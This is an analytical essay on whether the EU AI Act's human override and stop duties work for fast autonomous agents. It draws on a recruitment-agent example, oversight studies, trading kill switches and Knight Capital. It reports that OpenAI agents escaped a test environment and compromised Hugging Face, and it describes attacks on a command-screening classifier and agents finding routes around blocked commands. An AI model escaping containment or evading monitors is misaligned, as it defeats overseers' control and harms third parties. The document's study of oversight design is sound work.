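# The EU AI Act's override and stop duties applied to autonomous and agentic AI

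## What the override and stop duties say and which systems they cover

The *EU AI Act* (2024), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, governs the sale and use of artificial intelligence in the European Union. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices and sets requirements for a larger group, the high-risk AI systems, on matters such as accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. Article 14 covers human oversight. The override duty in Article 14(4)(d) requires that the person overseeing a system (the overseer) be able to set aside its output. The stop duty in Article 14(4)(e) requires that the overseer be able to intervene in the system or halt it.

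The EU institutions negotiated these rules before AI agents came into wide use. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software, with little human involvement. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act tacitly assumes a system's boundaries and risks stay fairly stable once it is on the market. The paper considers this assumption less reliable for software that acts and adapts by itself, and finds the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. The override and stop duties are a good test of that criticism because both presuppose a person who can intervene in time.

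### The wording of Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page on its AI Act Service Desk, gives the 27 July 2026 version of the article. The page marks text added or changed by the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that amended the Act that summer, and nothing in Article 14 is marked.

Paragraph 1 requires the design of a high-risk system, including its interface, to let natural persons (human beings, not companies) oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to match the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system before sale, "when technically feasible", or identify a measure for the deployer to put in place,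 or do both.

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to deliver the system so that the overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. Three concern understanding: knowing the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it, staying aware of the human tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias), and interpreting that output correctly. The override and stop duties cover the other two.

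Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, and to "otherwise disregard, override or reverse" its output. Under point (e), the overseer must be able "to intervene in the operation of the high-risk AI system" or to "interrupt the system through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure". The procedure must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state", a term the Act does not define.

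The provider bears most of the responsibility. A provider is the person or body that builds an AI system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name. A deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional use. A company that builds a system for its own use is both. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible for the full set of technical requirements that includes Article 14.

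Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply a system that the overseer can override and stop. It does not require anyone to do either, but the deployer has separate duties, including a duty to suspend use in certain cases.

It is unclear how much discretion "as appropriate and proportionate" gives providers. A provider might read it as permission to leave out a power that seems pointless for its system. On a stricter reading, the provider may vary only the form of each power. The stricter reading seems better because paragraph 3 ties oversight to autonomy. A system that works with less supervision calls for stronger measures, so it would be odd if a provider could cite that same autonomy as a reason to drop the stop function. No court has had to choose between these readings, since the duties do not yet apply. The qualification about technical feasibility applies only to measures that the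 provider builds into the system. A provider that cannot build a particular safeguard into its agent can still specify a measure for the deployer to take, such as cutting the agent's access to the company's email.

Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, goes further than Article 14 by calling, where appropriate, for built-in operational constraints that the system cannot itself override and for a system that responds to its human operator. Neither phrase appears in the article. Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation, but they create no obligations of their own. A court could therefore use recital 73 to decide what effective oversight means for an agent that can change its own settings, but an authority could not fine a provider for breaching the recital alone.

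### How a system comes to be high-risk

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs. A provider therefore cannot escape the Act by showing that its product is highly autonomous or adaptive. The definition's examples of outputs are "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", which can influence physical or virtual environments. The examples do not include actions. When an agent sends an email or deletes a file, the underlying model issues a request, known as a tool call, and the surrounding software carries it out. The request is fairly clearly an output. It is much less clear whether the deleted file is part of that output, and the scope of the power to "reverse" depends on the answer.

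Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which Article 6 defines. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Medical devices are the usual example. A system is also high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

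Article 14 does not apply to products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars and aircraft. The 2024 text applies only Article 6(1) and a handful of final provisions to them, so vehicle law governs oversight of a self-driving car. The Omnibus negotiators also wanted to define safety components more narrowly. Under a recital in the compromise text that accompanies the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an AI system fulfils a safety function when its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety. Systems that serve only user assistance, efficiency, convenience or automation are excluded. Another recital would let the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements for Annex I products where product law already gives equivalent protection.

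Neither route to high-risk classification depends on how autonomous a system is. A program that scores job applicants for a recruiter is high-risk even though it takes no action itself. An agent that writes code, orders office supplies and deletes files overnight may well not be high-risk, because none of those tasks is an Annex III use. Gardhouse and colleagues also conclude that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk. Article 14 does not require a stop function for an agent that is not high-risk, however much damage the agent could do.

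The AI Act Service Desk also says, according to the Polish news site Dziennik.pl, that the Act has no separate category for agents, but that an agent usually meets the definition of an AI system and is therefore covered by the existing rules. These are the prohibitions, the transparency duties, the high-risk requirements where the agent's use calls for them, and the provisions on the underlying model. The Commission describes its approach as preliminary because the technology is changing quickly. Gardhouse and colleagues quote the Service Desk as saying that an agent will contain at least one general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act sets separate rules for such models in their own chapter.

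### The Commission's draft guidelines

Classifying systems by intended purpose suits products with one job, but general-purpose agents have no single job, and their providers can describe them more or less as they like. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, is the fullest official treatment of this problem so far. The guidelines show how the Commission expects national authorities to approach a case, but they would not be binding even in final form, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

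Under the draft, if a provider's materials present a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat its intended purpose as including those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A line in the terms of service that forbids use in hiring will not help a provider whose advertising shows the product sorting job applications. Taken at face value, this would bring many office agents under Article 14, because vendors tend to sell them for almost any task. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the clarification, noting that lawyers previously could not say whether a provider's own description of an agent settled the matter or whether authorities could look at how people used it.

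A user can also turn an agent sold for other purposes into a high-risk system by changing its intended purpose to a high-risk one. Under Article 25, a company that does this becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties, including the override and stop functions, even though it did not write the software. The Omnibus eases this burden somewhat. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the amended article requires the original provider to cooperate by supplying documentation, information on known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system to a high-risk use.

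Human involvement has almost no bearing on whether a system is classified as high-risk. In the European Commission's view, classification depends only on whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use, and the presence of a person does not change that purpose. A provider therefore cannot take its system out of the high-risk class by adding a step in which someone approves the result. Article 14 requires the provider to ensure oversight because the system is high-risk. Removing the person from a low-risk process likewise does not make the system high-risk.

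Article 6(3) is the one place where the human role can affect whether a system is high-risk. Under this provision, which the Commission calls a filter, a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. How the work is divided between person and machine can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory. The provider assesses whether the filter applies, under the supervision of the authorities. The filter is never available to a system that performs profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as performance at work or reliability.

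Where several AI systems together materially influence an individual decision, the European Commission treats them as one system, so a provider cannot split an agent into small components and claim the exemption for each. The Commission applies the same rule to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" if those actions jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Procedural functions keep their exemption only if they are genuinely separable and do not feed into outputs that materially influence an individual case.

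The draft is not quite consistent here. A later paragraph makes the filter unavailable to any system that forms part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about a high-risk purpose. Read literally, that would make a translation module high-risk merely because an agent calls on it. The earlier passage, which includes the condition, more plausibly reflects what the Commission means, and a final version could easily correct the later one.

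The final guidelines do not seem to exist yet. In September 2026 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a Service Desk summary page, still presented the text as a draft, with a consultation that had run until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the guidelines by the end of 2026. Conclusions based on the draft, including those about linked agents, remain provisional until adoption.

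### When the duties begin to apply

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for products and safety components under Annex I. The recitals of the Council of the European Union's compromise text attribute the change to delays in setting up national authorities and in preparing the technical standards that were to show providers how to comply. The legislature fixed the new dates regardless of when the standards are ready, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses, and companies should not count on another extension.

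A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to Legal 500, this is assessed by type and model. Under the European Commission's draft, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. An agent that a private employer buys in the autumn of 2027 could therefore run for some time without any duty under Article 14. How long is hard to predict, because vendors often replace the model inside an agent with a newer one, which may or may not count as a significant design change.

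### A recruitment agent

In a hypothetical example, a software company sells a hiring agent to an employer. The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The employer names one of its recruiters as overseer. Each evening the recruiter enters the requirements for a post, and the agent carries out the task overnight through tool calls. It searches job boards, professional networks and the employer's own files for suitable people, and adds them to those who have applied. It scores and ranks all the candidates, then emails a rejection to every applicant below a certain rank. Finally, it closes the rejected applicants' files in the personnel database and opens new ones for the people it proposes to interview.

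The first two steps are high-risk on any reading. Annex III lists the recruitment and selection of people, and the European Commission's examples include a tool that searches online platforms and CV databases to produce a shortlist and a tool that ranks candidates against a job description. In the ranking example, recruiters keep full discretion to review and override the results, but the Commission still classifies the tool as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision.

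The provider must provide the override and stop functions for the whole agent, including its rejection emails and database entries. Taken alone, these two steps resemble systems that the draft exempts, one that sends personalised emails to acknowledge applications and another that organises information from CVs in a searchable internal database. The draft's examples do not include rejection emails. A program that only sends a rejection after a recruiter has decided on it would have a fair claim to be procedural, but here no person has decided, and the email carries out the agent's own ranking while the database entry records it. Because the steps are linked and serve one high-risk purpose, under the draft the agent is a single high-risk system from the first search to the last database entry. Scoring people's suitability from their personal data is also profiling, which rules out the filter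 in any case.

Article 14(4) fits the ranking step well, since a recruiter who finds the list unconvincing can disregard it. The paragraph's warning about automation bias applies especially to systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, and a person can only really "disregard" an output that has not yet taken effect. But the wording also covers other cases. "Reverse" implies that something has already happened, and the stop duty applies to the system's operation, regardless of what has happened to its outputs.

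Article 14(5) is also evidence that the Act does not always require a person to review a system's output before anyone acts on it. It covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by features such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some law enforcement and border uses. The legislature wrote prior confirmation into this one case, so it can hardly have meant to require it implicitly for every other high-risk system.

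So Article 14 does not plainly oblige the software company to hold back the rejections until the recruiter has seen the ranking. Without such a hold, the recruiter can disregard the ranking in the morning, but the agent will have acted on it hours earlier. The text seems written for a person who reviews an output before it takes effect. What must the provider build so that the overseer can actually override and stop a system that does not wait for review?

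## When the system acts faster than a person can respond

The obvious thing for the provider to build is a stop button. How much good the button does depends on what the system gets done before anyone presses it. A human stop has four stages: the fault occurs, a person notices it, the person decides to halt the system, and the command takes effect. The system goes on working the whole time. If it takes r actions per second, the number of actions between the fault and the halt is

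N = r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

with the times in seconds.

Suppose the recruitment agent misreads one of the requirements for a post and begins to reject qualified applicants, sending two emails a second. The recruiter happens to be online, notices after ten minutes, thinks for half a minute and presses the button. The agent takes five seconds to halt. By then it has sent 2 × (600 + 30 + 5) = 1,270 emails. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

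| Change to the example | Total delay | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 635 seconds | 1,270 |
| The button works instantly | 630 seconds | 1,260 |
| The recruiter decides instantly | 605 seconds | 1,210 |
| The recruiter notices after five minutes | 335 seconds | 670 |
| The recruiter notices after one minute | 95 seconds | 190 |
| The agent sends one email every 30 seconds | 635 seconds | about 21 |

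Noticing takes up 94% of the delay, so even an instantaneous stop button would save only ten messages out of 1,270. The sending rate matters even more than the time spent noticing, because it multiplies all three delays. The provider can also set the rate in advance without knowing who will be on duty.

Ten minutes is probably too short an estimate for an agent that works at night. N also cannot exceed the number of messages the agent has to send. At two messages a second, the agent would finish a batch of 1,000 in 500 seconds. The recruiter in the example would notice only after all the messages had been sent, when even a working stop button could not prevent any of them.

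A company running an AI system can take days to notice a fault, because it may first have to find out that its own system caused it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

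### How well people notice

The formula treats noticing as a delay, which assumes that the person always notices eventually. If each action must wait for a person's approval, the system's speed no longer matters, but the person still has to recognise a bad action when it appears. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) calls the powers of review and intervention inseparable for a similar reason.

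*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports the largest recent test of approval steps. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a mock environment and approved or refused its commands. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier, a program that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers' refusals also fell with repetition, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

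Anthropic sells this product and used the results to justify making the automatic check the default, so an independent replication would be useful. The testers also had nothing at stake, and an engineer working on a live database would probably be more careful. Still, the testers had unlimited time to decide, and the dangerous command was on the screen. Anthropic found that in ordinary use, people refuse 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the agent's plans. People may examine a few plans more carefully than many single commands, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

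The testers' command was visibly dangerous, but *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied faults with no visible sign on the screen. In the study, 36 people each completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, failed the supplied checks in others, and in others passed the checks but contained a defect. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects that passed the checks. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

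Participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects after seeing their results from the first half of the study, compared with 10 of 36 before. Their confidence hardly changed. A visible failure also seemed to make them more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a failed check, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 figure covers only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Higher self-rated Python skill was associated with better detection, but experience with agents was not.

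A mistaken rejection is a silent defect in this sense. The rejection email reads the same whether or not the applicant was qualified, so the recruiter can spot the mistake only by going back to the file. If nobody checks, the first sign of the fault may be a complaint weeks later.

Human supervision helps in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operate a computer screen, on pages designed to trick users into unwanted choices. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants fell for the tricks less often when supervising the agent, largely because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. Although they were watching a single task live, eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly.

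### Stops that people leave unused

A person who notices the fault still has to act on it. In aviation, for example, airline policy generally requires the crew to abandon the landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around, when the approach to the runway is unstable, such as when the aircraft is coming in too fast. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around.

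These crews are highly trained, and their own lives depend on the landing. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) draws on surveys of pilots and managers to explain why crews nearly always continue to land when a go-around is available and mandatory. Pilots did not consider the criteria realistic and had little awareness of the risk. Managers seldom followed up when a crew ignored the policy, and the industry had come to accept this.

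Some of those decisions may have been reasonable. Crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, and Blajev and Curtis concede that the existing criteria may call for go-arounds on very low-risk approaches. The 3% figure measures compliance with a rule, and most of the remaining 97% landed safely. But a 16-year study by the Foundation found that going around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway.

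People may fail to use a stop even when it takes almost no effort. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of a station escalator near Boston in February 2026, with his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he later died. This is a single, unusual case. Perez also had two language models classify reports of AI harm, and they found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents. The true share is probably lower, because reports of harm tend to leave out cases where somebody stopped the system in time. Agentic systems that could have had a stop but did not mostly lacked the technical capacity for one, which suggests that unwilling overseers are only part of the problem.

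*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists what overseers need before they can intervene: authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and, when several people share the task, coordination. It treats the drawbacks of intervening separately. The recruiter who halts the agent on a suspicion delays every application in the queue, and may have to explain the delay to a manager if the suspicion was wrong. A provider can help the recruiter decide faster by showing the evidence clearly, but no interface can make the recruiter willing to take that risk.

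### Letting the machine stop first

Gardhouse and colleagues see these difficulties as a flaw in Article 14 itself. They argue that paragraph 4 naively assumes that human overseers can follow a system's relevant behaviour in real time and that halting the system is technically feasible. Agents can work at superhuman speed and scale, sometimes together with other agents, and people understand little of how agents reach their decisions. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026), a shorter version of the argument, adds that the article treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, whereas controlling an agent depends on technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logging.

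The first part of the objection is strong. If a person must follow each rejection as it goes out, no interface will make two a second manageable. The second part goes too far. Article 14(4)(a) expressly includes detecting anomalies among the purposes of monitoring, and paragraph 3 allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system. The article does not require the overseer to spot the anomaly unaided.

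A provider could therefore have the machine stop first and call a person afterwards. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops a general version of this idea. Before the agent starts, the person responsible for it sets its rules and limits and the conditions under which it must hand back control. Afterwards, the person reviews what the agent did and revises the limits for the next run. The paper's example is an agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and periodically checking the overall pattern would be too coarse to protect a confidential draft, for example.

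*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes something similar for computer security, where a defender may need to isolate a compromised machine before anyone can consult a person. An accountable person authorises a class of actions in advance, and the system may take those actions at full speed, subject to a later audit. Every action in the class must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The system needs approval for any other action, and may not take it if there is no time to get approval. A rejection email would be hard to include in such a class, because the applicant may read it within seconds.

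The recruitment agent could have three kinds of automatic control:

- A rate cap limits how fast it sends. At one rejection every 30 seconds, a batch of 1,000 takes a little over eight hours, which is acceptable for an overnight job.
- A count limit halts it after, say, 50 rejections until the recruiter releases more. No more than 50 messages can then go out, however long the recruiter takes to notice a fault.
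- A trigger halts it when something specific looks wrong, such as a sudden rise in the share of applicants it rejects. If the trigger needs ten seconds to detect the change and the agent five to halt, 30 messages go out at the original speed. The time to decide drops out of the formula because somebody made the decision in advance.

Gardhouse and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. A kill switch that responds to triggering events works only if someone can specify those events beforehand, and agents often operate in situations that nobody foresaw. This is a serious problem for triggers but a much smaller one for rate caps and count limits, which restrict the number of actions whatever the fault. However, they don't limit the severity of each action, so a cap of one action a minute would not protect against an agent whose first action deletes the personnel database.

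Triggers also miss things that people could have foreseen. In Anthropic's study, the automatic check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened it and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Those examples were deliberately hard, so the rate in normal use may well be lower. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

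The person called in when the agent halts has the same limits as any other overseer. A halt is a visible failure, and the results of Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people pay closer attention just after one. But if the trigger is too sensitive and the agent halts fifty times a night, the recruiter will probably start releasing it by habit, much as Anthropic's testers approved commands.

### Whether an automatic stop satisfies the duty

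Baum and colleagues say that oversight through limits set in advance is "arguably in line with" Article 14. The article's wording gives some support for this view but also some reason to doubt it.

Article 14(4) concerns what natural persons are "enabled" to do, and a trigger that halts the agent while the recruiter sleeps does not enable the recruiter to do anything. On the plain wording, a system that could halt itself but gave its overseer no way to intervene or halt it would breach the stop duty, even if its triggers were faster and more reliable than any person.

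Supporters of automatic stops can point to recital 73 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*), which lists built-in constraints among the human oversight measures. The legislature evidently thought that a control could count as human oversight even when a machine applies it. But the same sentence calls for both these constraints and a responsive system, and it does not suggest that the constraints can replace the operator.

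Whether an automatic limit counts as intervention by the recruiter depends largely on who sets it. If the recruiter chooses a maximum of 50 rejections a night and can change it, the halt at 50 carries out a decision the recruiter made a few hours earlier, and the recruiter has intervened in the system's operation in a fairly natural sense. If the provider fixes the number in the software and the recruiter cannot change it, the halt carries out the provider's decision. The limit may be an excellent safety measure under paragraph 3, but it adds nothing to what the overseer can do.

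The override duty is harder to satisfy in advance, because it concerns decisions "in any particular situation". A recruiter who sets a limit in the evening does not yet know what the situation will be at three in the morning. An automatic stop can make up for this if the agent stays halted until the recruiter releases it. The unsent rejections are then outputs that the recruiter can still disregard, and the decision whether to continue concerns a particular situation. This gives the recruiter back a decision that the agent's speed had taken away. If the agent restarts by itself after a minute, or looks for another way to finish the task, it continues without any human decision.

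Claude Code shows why this detail matters, although a coding tool is not normally a high-risk system. According to Anthropic, when the automatic check blocks a command, the agent usually finds a safer route by itself or asks the user. The product returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. That may be sensible for software development, but in a high-risk system a provider could not rely on such a block alone to meet either duty, because the agent may continue before anyone has had a chance to intervene.

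A stop button alone would be no better. If an agent sends two emails a second while its overseer is asleep, the overseer will almost always press the button too late. Such a button hardly makes oversight effective, as paragraph 1 requires, or suits the system's level of autonomy, as paragraph 3 requires, though a provider might argue that it meets point (e) to the letter.

The most convincing reading is that a provider of a fast system needs both automatic limits and a manual stop. Caps and triggers limit how many actions the system takes in the minutes or hours before a person responds, and the manual stop covers faults that the provider did not anticipate when setting the triggers. EU law already requires algorithmic trading firms to combine automatic limits with a manual stop. The provider would also do well to build the limits in and switch them on by default because, as Gardhouse and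 colleagues read the Act, deployers have no clear obligation to implement oversight measures that a provider only recommends.

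## The kill function in algorithmic trading as a precedent

In algorithmic trading, software buys and sells shares or other financial instruments and decides at least one detail of each order, such as its price, size or timing. It can send thousands of orders in the time a trader takes to read one, so EU lawmakers had to address software that acts faster than people years before they wrote the AI Act. The main law is *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), known as MiFID II. Article 17 requires firms that trade by algorithm to keep their systems resilient, set trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets out detailed rules for these firms, and Delegated Regulation 2017/584 does the same for the exchanges and other venues where they trade.

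These rules and Article 14 of the AI Act will seldom apply to the same system, because trading as such is not an Annex III use. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), confirms that AI-based trading is currently outside the high-risk class, although the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review. The trading rules therefore do not establish how a provider can comply with Article 14, but they are a useful precedent because they show what EU lawmakers required once they accepted that nobody could follow each action.

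Some firms have a trader authorise each order, but the rules on algorithmic trading still apply to them. ESMA counts this as algorithmic trading because the software has still determined details of the order. The European Commission takes a similar position on high-risk AI systems in its draft guidelines.

### Powers before, during and after a trade

Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 is the closest thing in EU law to a stop button for fast software. According to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, a firm must be able to cancel immediately, in an emergency, any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues to which it is connected. This kill functionality covers orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the chapter that contains the article, also requires the firm to be able to identify the algorithm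 and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. The firm needs this information to cancel one faulty algorithm's orders without cancelling all the others.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) lets a firm use a combination of procedures and switches suited to its systems instead of a single button, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them. Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act gives providers similar freedom by allowing a "similar procedure", but it has no single-decision test. Such a test would be useful, because a recruiter who has to stop the agent's search, emails and database entries in three separate programs has a kind of stop procedure, but a slow one.

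An order is an offer to trade. Once another party accepts it, the order has executed and there is a contract, which the kill functionality cannot cancel. Article 12 also does not expressly require the firm to switch off the algorithm, which could keep sending new orders after the old ones are cancelled. Under the AI Act, cancelling an unexecuted order is closer to disregarding an output under the override duty than to halting a system under the stop duty. In an emergency, a firm will usually need to both cancel its unexecuted orders and stop the algorithm.

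Article 15 deals with orders that have not yet left the firm. It requires five kinds of pre-trade control:

- price collars, which block orders priced too far from the market;
- a maximum value for an order;
- a maximum volume for an order;
- a maximum number of messages to a venue;
- a throttle on repeated executions, which counts how often a trading strategy has run and, after a set number, disables the system until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

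The throttle is essentially the count limit that would halt the recruitment agent after 50 rejections. In principle, ESMA expects every firm to have all five controls for every instrument it trades by algorithm. A firm that omits one because it is not relevant, or because another control already serves its purpose, must justify the omission in its annual self-assessment. The AI Act provides for the overseer's powers "as appropriate and proportionate" but sets out no comparable procedure for omitting one.

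Article 16 requires firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function independent of that trader must do the monitoring. ESMA does not count the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders, and it considers that an IT department lacks the powers to challenge traders.

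The venue can also act without the firm. *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, the UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) copy of an article in Delegated Regulation 2017/584, requires venues to limit how many orders each member can send per second and to be able to suspend a member's or trader's access on their own initiative. The FCA's copy of the wider regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, adds that venues must operate their own kill functionality, for use when a member asks for help because it is technically unable to delete its orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension.

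The power to undo a trade is separate and belongs to the venue. Under the same article, the venue must be able to cancel or revoke transactions if its trading system or its mechanisms for managing volatility malfunction. Article 48 of MiFID II more broadly requires a regulated market to be able to cancel, vary or correct any transaction in exceptional cases. A firm that regrets its algorithm's purchases can ask the venue to undo them but cannot do so alone, which makes sense because the seller may have relied on the deal.

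| Stage of the order | Who can act | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet sent | The firm | Block it through pre-trade controls (2017/589, Article 15) |
| Sent but not executed | The firm | Cancel it through the kill functionality (2017/589, Article 12) |
| Sent but not executed | The venue | Cancel it in specified circumstances (2017/584, Article 18) |
| Executed | The venue | Cancel the trade after certain malfunctions (2017/584, Article 18) or in exceptional cases (MiFID II, Article 48) |

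These rules remain current. Better Regulation lists no known changes to Article 12 since January 2018, and ESMA bases its 2026 guidance on Articles 15 and 16. The venue rules may change sooner. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on SI notification, the volume cap and transparency calculations* (2025) explains that ESMA has consulted on recasting them to cover circuit breakers, which pause trading after sharp price movements. In September 2026, however, the EU's legal database still listed the venue rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), as in force.

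### An emergency from alert to cancellation

Suppose at 10:00:00 an investment firm's algorithm starts buying shares because of a faulty data feed. It sends 20 orders a second to three venues. Each order is small enough, and close enough to the market price, to pass the pre-trade controls. Half the orders are filled immediately, and the rest wait in the venues' order books.

The monitoring system raises an alert at 10:00:05, the latest moment that Article 16 allows. By then the algorithm has sent 100 orders. The trader in charge and a risk officer both see the alert. According to ESMA, the firm can stop using the algorithm for one instrument, one market or one client, stop using it entirely, cancel orders, withdraw from the market or use the kill functionality. The trader and the risk officer take 20 seconds to agree that the firm must stop the algorithm and cancel its orders. Because the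 firm can trace every order to the algorithm that sent it, it can do this without interrupting the rest of its business.

The firm's systems need another five seconds to shut off the algorithm and withdraw its orders. If the connection to one venue has failed, the firm can ask that venue to cancel the orders there. When the emergency ends at 10:00:30, the algorithm has sent 600 orders and the firm has cancelled 300 of them. The other 300 have executed, so the firm now owns shares it never wanted and may have to sell at a loss.

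The law specifies only the first five of those thirty seconds. Article 12 requires cancellation to be immediate but sets no time limit for people to decide to cancel. The five seconds also run from an event that the monitoring system has to recognise. If the firm has not configured the system to detect a faulty data feed, the alert may come much later or not at all.

### Knight Capital

The American broker Knight Capital had no such alert on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the accident to a software update on eight servers. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. That server still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and customer orders meant for the new code activated it. The function had originally counted the shares bought or sold for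 each customer order so that it could stop when the order was complete. Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the function, so it no longer stopped when an order was complete.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router sent millions of orders to the market while processing 212 customer orders. The router's orders resulted in more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC's press release gives 4 million as the number of orders, but the settlement order gives it as the number of executions and does not state exactly how many orders there were. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

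Knight's four million executions in 45 minutes averaged almost 1,500 a second. At that rate, even if an alert had come after five seconds and trading had halted instantly, Knight would have made about 7,400 unwanted trades. If a person had taken another minute to decide, that would have added nearly 90,000. A manual stop would still have been valuable, because disconnecting the router after five minutes would have prevented roughly eight-ninths of the executions.

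Knight's staff had many chances to notice the problem. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails naming the defunct function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring tool did not display limits or generate automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

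According to the SEC, Knight also had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and its technology staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so further customer orders triggered the old function on those servers too.

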